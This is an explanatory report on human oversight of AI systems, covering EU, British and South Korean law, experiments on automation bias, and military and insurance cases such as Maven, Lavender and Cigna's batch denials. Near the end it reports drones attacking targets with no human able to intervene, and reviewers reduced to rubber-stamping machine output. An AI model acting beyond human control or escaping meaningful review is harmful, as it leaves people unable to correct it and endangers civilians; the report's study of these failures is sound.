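The Digital Omnibus added two more prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. A general image generator is prohibited only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it.

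Most of these bans apply even if a human reviews the system's output. A company that scrapes billions of faces from the internet breaks the law even if trained staff check every match. But the EU relaxes two of the bans on conditions that include human judgement. The police may not predict crimes from a profile alone, but they may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. They may also use live face recognition to look for a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. Even then, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output.

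The EU could agree on prohibitions more easily than the CCW partly because it can pass such a law without the consent of every member state. It also mostly banned practices that few European companies or governments depended on. Police forces did want live face recognition, and the ban on it has the longest list of exceptions. Similarly, states gave up blinding lasers, which they needed less than landmines, with much less resistance.

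Enforcement has been slow. A year after the first bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That analysis says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, whereas an official review published by the Council of the EU says the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2026. Both dates have some basis in the Act, because its penalties chapter has applied since August 2025 but the authorities' powers to investigate AI systems followed a year later.

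### The military exclusion

The AI Act's oversight requirements do not apply to weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The full wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

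The Act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding military AI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces. They are that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The first reason is legally sound. The second was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, because in 2026 the governments negotiating in Geneva deleted several of the safeguards that would have made international law more specific.

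The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to an air force and a police force must still meet the Act's requirements for police use. National security is harder to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. Preventing a bombing may be a matter of national security when an intelligence service does it and of public security when detectives do. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the Act does not take enough account of this difficulty. An agency that wants to avoid oversight duties has a reason to describe its work as national security.

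### Decisions taken by a machine alone

Unlike the AI Act, which regulates systems, Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers individual decisions. Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal of a loan is a typical case. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work.

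A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm" after each automated decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, recommends the GDPR as a model for companies planning oversight under the AI Act.

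In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement had been little more than symbolic and that Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA, citing trade secrecy, would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

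The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a calculation it did not know, and the agency would have had no duty to explain one that did not count as a decision. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected has not invoked it.

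The SCHUFA ruling is probably the clearest legal answer so far to the problem of people rubber-stamping a machine's output. Its test is how much that output determines the result, whereas Article 14 is mostly about whether a person had the means to intervene. By the same reasoning, software that proposes military targets would be making the decision if officers almost always approved its proposals, much as Boulanin and colleagues argued. But the ruling interprets the GDPR, which does not cover military operations.

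The protection may weaken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the cases in which fully automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would also let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

### The British and South Korean versions

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can also issue regulations on which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

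Under Article 36's proposal, a weapon without meaningful human control would be unlawful, whereas British law usually allows a company to take a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. The company must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. For other decisions, a human may become involved only afterwards, and only if the person asks. An applicant who never learns why a landlord's software rejected them, or who has already found another flat, may see little point in asking.

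South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses to provide for human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring, lending and criminal investigations. Businesses must also manage risks, explain results as far as technology allows, and keep records. The Act is much less detailed than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about what a supervisor must be able to do.

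South Korea's law also has weaker sanctions than the EU AI Act and no list of prohibited practices comparable to Article 5. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and a business that fails to supervise its system can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so an employer that only uses a hiring tool it bought probably has no duty comparable to the one Article 26 places on deployers. Like the EU, South Korea exempts defence and national security systems.

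### Military control and civilian oversight compared

The table compares the European rules, including those that do not yet apply, with the law of war and the text that governments adopted in Geneva in September 2026.

| | Civilian oversight | Military control |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Providers, who design for oversight, and deployers, who appoint the overseers | States, and the people who plan or decide on an attack |
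| What they must control | The system's operation and the risks it poses to people's health, safety and rights | The use and effects of a weapon in an attack |
| At what moment | Throughout use, with a check before acting on some biometric matches | Before launch; governments disagree about how much control must continue afterwards |
| What nobody may do | Ten practices under Article 5 | Attack civilians or use indiscriminate weapons; no general ban on autonomous weapons |
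| Who enforces it | National regulators, the Commission for some systems, and courts | Mostly each state's own commanders and courts, and occasionally an international court |
| What remedy the affected person has | Complaint, explanation, human review of some decisions, and compensation in some cases | Usually none that the person can claim directly |

The largest differences are in the last two rows. Under the AI Act, a regulator can order a company to correct or withdraw a system within 15 working days at most. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the oversight duties, and 35 million euros or 7 per cent for prohibited practices. No outside inspector has comparable powers over a missile. Victims of air strikes have also had little success in court. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected compensation claims over a 2009 strike near Kunduz,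 Afghanistan, that a German colonel had ordered. The court held that German state liability law did not cover military operations abroad.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an army cannot warn a target or wait for an appeal. But governments also wrote the civilian rules largely for others, above all companies, while in Geneva they were writing rules for their own forces. The AI Act supports this explanation. It gives public authorities that deploy AI until 2030 to bring older systems into line, allows legal exemptions from the two-person check for police and border guards, and leaves each member state to decide whether and how far regulators may fine public bodies.

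### One face-matching program, at a border and in targeting

Face-matching software turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for the faces on a list, and reports a match if two are similar enough. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people in a day and five of them are on the list. The software finds all five, but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. Its operators receive about 15 alerts, about ten of them wrong. Very accurate software can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags, so somebody has to check which alerts are correct.

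Using airport cameras to compare arriving passengers with a list of wanted people would be high-risk, unlike using a gate that only checks whether travellers match their passport photographs. The software company would have to design the system for oversight, and the border agency would have to appoint trained officers with the authority to reject a match. Two of them would have to confirm each match before anyone acted on it, unless the law waived that rule. The ban on live face recognition in public places would not apply, because the Act's preamble does not count border control areas as public places. The ban on scraping would still apply to a company that scraped images to build its face database.

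EU border law entitles a passenger whom the guards wrongly turn away to written reasons and an appeal, although the appeal does not let them in while it is pending. Once the AI Act's rules apply, they can usually demand an explanation of the software's role, and they can complain to the regulator, which for border systems will normally be a data protection authority. If the agency was using the cameras before December 2027 and does not change them significantly, it may not have to meet the oversight requirements until August 2030.

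If an army runs the same program on drone video with a list of enemy commanders, Article 2(3) exempts this use from the AI Act's duties, even if the code is unchanged. The stop button and the logs may still be there, but the Act does not require the army to use them. In states that have joined Additional Protocol I, the officers who plan the attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Protocol does not require a second reviewer.

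The officers also have to establish more than the border guards do. A correct match may justify taking a passenger aside for questioning, but it does not by itself justify an attack, because the commander may have surrendered or may be standing in a crowd of children. Someone has to check for this shortly before the strike, and face-matching software cannot do it.

The ICRC would ban a drone that attacks by itself as soon as it finds a facial match, because such a weapon targets people. Under the Geneva definition, however, a state could argue that the drone is not autonomous because loading one man's face into it amounts to selecting a specific target beforehand. The definition probably does cover the drone, since the software alone identifies which person in the street is him, but the adopted text does not settle the point.

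Armies already use face matching for decisions less final than a strike. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Israeli forces had used it at checkpoints in Gaza, and that it had sometimes flagged civilians as wanted militants. It flagged the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained and interrogated for two days before releasing him. He was in many ways in a similar position to a passenger stopped at a border, but he had no regulator to complain to and no right to learn how the match was made.

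## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Rules on human control and oversight assume that the person in charge will notice when a machine is wrong and correct it. Researchers have tested this assumption on radiologists, recruiters, bank staff, army cadets and thousands of members of the public. People catch some of the machine's errors but miss many, and they add errors of their own by rejecting correct advice.

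### Two ways to fail

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The soldiers could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. They say an error in an automated aid started the chain, and the army's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the failures more likely.

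In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

People were formally in control in all three cases. The Patriot crews accepted wrong advice from their systems, which is automation bias. The term also covers overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The Vincennes crew overrode correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Avoiding one failure can make the other more likely. For example, telling operators to be more suspicious of their system after a Patriot accident may lead to more cases like the Vincennes.

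### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose software classifies 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and a reviewer checks every answer. The reviewer corrects half of the software's errors but also overturns one in ten of its right answers.

| Software's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right answers the reviewer overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
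| 10 | 5 | 99 | 104 |

The reviewer is equally good in each row but improves the result only in the first, because better software leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*, where *e* is the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. This reviewer breaks even when the software is wrong in one case out of six. Real reviewers may overrule good software less often, but they may also catch fewer of its errors as a result.

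A reviewer who increases the total number of errors can still protect civilians. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of which are civilian vehicles, and the reviewer can only cancel attacks. The same reviewer would cancel 90 lawful attacks and 50 unlawful ones. Total errors would rise from 100 to 140, but the number of civilian vehicles hit would fall by half. Lawmakers trying to protect civilians could reasonably accept that, though a hospital could less easily accept a reviewer who dismissed 90 correct cancer warnings.

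In experiments, people working with an AI are sometimes more accurate than the AI alone and sometimes less. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69 per cent of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The researchers who ran that study also asked people to classify pictures of birds. People alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

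Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.23). Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems, as oversight rules usually require.

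Most of that AI was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI only and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people did better with AI than without it (0.53). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the authors checked small samples of their work.

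Neither average shows that organisations should remove their reviewers. The experiments vary widely, and the researchers could tell whether the human or the machine performed better after seeing the results, whereas an employer installing new software may not know whether it is better than the staff. An average score also gives all mistakes equal weight, but oversight often exists to prevent a few very bad ones.

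### How often people follow wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The results show that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts on a task they usually perform well. They do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in hospitals, because clinical systems make far fewer errors and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

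A machine's omissions can be just as serious. Sánchez also describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the same cases without AI, apparently because the lack of a prompt reassured them.

In another experiment in the review, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The word "separately" in the EU's two-person rule for face matches is therefore important, because a second officer who has already seen a colleague confirm the match may simply agree.

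Studies of current medical practice are more reassuring. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. In 2026 *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reported that a classifier could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had a language model's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors with help had not simply copied the model's conclusions. But neither result measures how often the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. To measure that, researchers have to know which answers were wrong, and usually they plant the errors themselves.

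### Aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a national security setting, with an online experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong and described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

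Across all conditions, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to have made people more willing to defer. These rates count helpful and harmful changes together.

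In a follow-up study in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, but the public made no such distinction.

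This is encouraging for armies, but military training was not the only difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets had studied more science, scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent, and took part three years later. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it cannot isolate the effect of the academy's training. The cadets also did the exercise in a classroom for bonus points, and the time limit was the only condition they shared with a Patriot crew under attack.

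The reported rate at which both groups rejected correct advice, about 45 per cent of trials, is probably too high. It would make overriding right advice by far the more common failure. The paper describes the count as limited to advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are almost as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice should have produced. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched a participant's first answer, and to treat keeping that answer as a rejection. The comparison of wrong advice does not have this problem.

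### Recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's research service tested the kind of oversight that the AI Act requires. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well an applicant they had picked performed in an earlier task. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

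The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so the warning did not make them noticeably more careful with the biased one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI shifted their preference from women to men and left Italian applicants at a disadvantage. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals often departed from the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Both failures occurred in the same experiment, since the professionals ignored much of the useful advice but still absorbed some of the discrimination. A regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI would have thought the oversight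 was working well.

An American experiment found much greater deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to shortlist three of five candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Some participants followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

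The difference probably has to do with what each group could see. The researchers made the American candidates equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean passing over an obviously better person. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and they had already stated which of these they valued. If so, oversight is weakest when the choice is close and the reviewer has no strong view, which is also when a biased system can do harm without anyone noticing.

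### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green (2021) used earlier evidence of this kind to argue that lawmakers rely on a safeguard that does not work. Of the 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals he examined from around the world, some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

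A token reviewer is enough to satisfy the letter of laws that take the first approach. The second depends on people using their discretion well, and Green cites police in London who judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The third approach requires reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the system and to weigh all relevant information. Green argues that people often already have this freedom and use it badly, that explanations do not reliably help, and that people keep deferring to machines even after training and instructions to check.

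Green concludes that these policies fail to protect people and also do harm, because they make faulty systems seem safe to adopt and shift blame to front-line staff. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) offers some support, reporting an experiment in which involving a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Green's. As Green acknowledges, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and the people classifying birds improved on their algorithm. The judges' overrides are also difficult to assess, because a risk score predicts only whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. A judge must consider other things too, so an override is not necessarily an error, though the racial disparity is harder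 to excuse. The studies do show that it is unsafe to assume, without a test, that a particular group of reviewers can do the job.

Under Green's alternative, a public body that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. Without that evidence, the body could not use the algorithm, even with a human reviewer. This is stricter than the EU's Article 14, which does not require such evidence.

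### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a machine for years may also become worse at doing the task without it. A 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent over 1,443 procedures. However, the study was not randomised, and the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas.

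A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3 per cent after they lost it, which was no real change once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

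The Norwegian figures are consistent with a small loss among experienced doctors, but hardly with one as large as in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

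Colonoscopy may also be an unusually favourable case, because the doctor still steers the instrument and watches the screen throughout, and so keeps practising. An officer who used to pick out targets from drone video and now only approves a machine's selections gets much less practice and could lose more skill.

### Which remedies work

The evidence on **training** is mixed. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped. The cadets' results suggest that a longer education might help. More specific preparation had a measurable effect in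 the American hiring experiment, where people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

Experience in the task itself seems to help people somewhat to catch machine errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of seniority, though among only 20 trainee radiologists who judged written cases. Employers cannot provide this experience through a short course.

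Explanations are a less dependable remedy than their popularity with lawmakers suggests. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways too. A plausible reason for the conflict, based on research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase it. For example, a box around a suspicious spot on an X-ray lets a doctor check that spot, while a fluent paragraph defending a diagnosis may only make it more persuasive. The European recruiters and lenders had an explanation of how each characteristic had affected the score behind every recommendation, but still did not correct the discrimination.

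**Deciding before seeing the machine's answer** has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, because people have to think about the case for themselves. It does not eliminate the problem. In both aircraft experiments, participants decided first, and the comparison group still followed wrong advice in almost a fifth of cases. The reviewer also has to do the whole task, so the employer loses some of the time it bought the software to save.

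Reviewers may correct more machine errors when doing so takes less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A hiring tool therefore discourages corrections if it lets a recruiter confirm a rejection with one click but requires a written justification to reverse it.

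**Seeded test errors** are wrong answers that a supervisor deliberately mixes in with the real ones. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite gives the idea some indirect support. It found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, probably because people who regularly meet errors keep looking for them. The experiments described here planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, not to improve it, so it remains unproven that the practice helps people catch real mistakes.

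It has a more certain use as a measurement. An employer who knows which answers are wrong can count how many of them a reviewer corrects and how many right answers the reviewer overturns. Working out whether review reduces total errors also requires the machine's own error rate, which can come from testing the software on cases with known answers.

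## What happens when systems outpace human review

A reviewer who catches most of the planted errors in a test still needs enough time on the job to look at each case and enough knowledge to judge it. A machine can outpace its reviewers by acting before anyone can intervene, by producing more than they can examine, or by doing work whose quality they cannot assess.

These problems call for different remedies. An employer can deal with volume by hiring more people. But adding sailors would not give a Phalanx gun crew more than a few seconds before a missile hits, and an extra week would not help most people check a proof in number theory.

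### The arithmetic of volume

The number of people needed to review everything a system produces depends on two things:

reviewers needed = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

In 2025 Frank Whitworth, the admiral who led the US agency for satellite intelligence, said that the Pentagon's Maven system could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, a targeting cell would need 500 people reviewing at any moment, or 1,500 over a day of three shifts. Thirty minutes may well be too little for a building with people in it.

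Armies adopt such systems partly to avoid needing that many people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 American soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq War. The older cell had relied on more than 2,000 staff. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the formula gives the time left for each case:

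minutes per review = 60 × reviewers ÷ decisions per hour

Twenty people facing 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 72 seconds for each, provided they did nothing else.

The same thing can happen in a benefits office. Suppose ten caseworkers check 50 suspicious claims an hour, at 12 minutes each, and the office then buys software that flags 300 an hour. The office now needs 60 caseworkers to keep spending 12 minutes on each claim. If it keeps only ten, each claim gets two minutes. The caseworkers will have to skim to keep up, even if no manager tells them to.

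| | Decisions per hour | Minutes for a proper review | Reviewers needed | Reviewers available | Minutes left per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting cell, 1,000 strikes a day | 42 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 29 |
| Targeting cell, every recommendation | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Benefits office before the software | 50 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Benefits office with the software | 300 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 2 |

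These figures leave no time for breaks or for asking a colleague. Requiring two people to check each case, as the EU does for face matches, doubles the staff needed.

### Review times in Gaza, Iran and health insurance

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the account excerpted by Longreads (2024), officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review 180 names an hour. The check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian.

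The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account in a reply to *The Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and require a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because much of the reply concerns what the rules require, while Abraham's sources described what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and an officer with 20 seconds to review a target has little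 chance of noticing either.

No comparable figure for review time has come out for the American campaign in Iran in 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The system marks possible targets on satellite images and drone video. A user can select one, compare the aircraft available to attack it, and order the strike on the same screen. Many reports credited Anthropic's Claude, which is built into Maven, with choosing the targets, but Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven itself mattered more.

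Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop reported his statement when the number of targets had passed 5,500. Experts cited by Tech Brew thought that human oversight was becoming a rubber stamp. Both claims could be true, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still made the final decision.

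The pace of the strikes alone does not show whether people reviewed each target carefully. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour, so a team with 21 people on duty around the clock could have given each one half an hour. Planners had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, also defends the system by saying that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If so, software could make a targeting cell many times faster without anyone thinking less about each target.

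But analysts who gather the data themselves may also notice when two sources disagree. If Maven can recommend 1,000 targets an hour and people examine only the top 42, the software has already chosen which targets they review. Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Reviewers cannot easily do that if they never see the alternatives.

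ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A relatively simple program called PXDX checked whether each test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those it covered for the patient's illness. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

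At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take the doctors about 100 hours in total. Cigna's target for a different task, approving treatment in advance, was four minutes, and doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time, according to an article republished by PNHP, an American physicians' group. At four minutes each, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 60 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be inefficient and acknowledged that it would mean hiring many more doctors, which Cigna chose not to pay for.

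Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the program speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review comes after treatment, so no patient loses care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, contested its refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

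### Speed and the lost radio link

A pilot who flies a drone by radio needs to receive video from it and send it commands. A jammer blocks these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. It works best near the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy, which is also when the pilot would make the last decision about whether to attack. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, but the cable limits their range and can snag. The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

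Drones that operate without human control after a person has chosen the target were already in use when craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* described a more radical case. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front, switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. Nobody could see their video or contact them. Piloted drones sent afterwards to look found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

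The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The news site InternetUA also reported that a Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous drones. But if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people controlled where and when the drones went but had no influence over what happened afterwards, so even an alert supervisor could not have stopped them.

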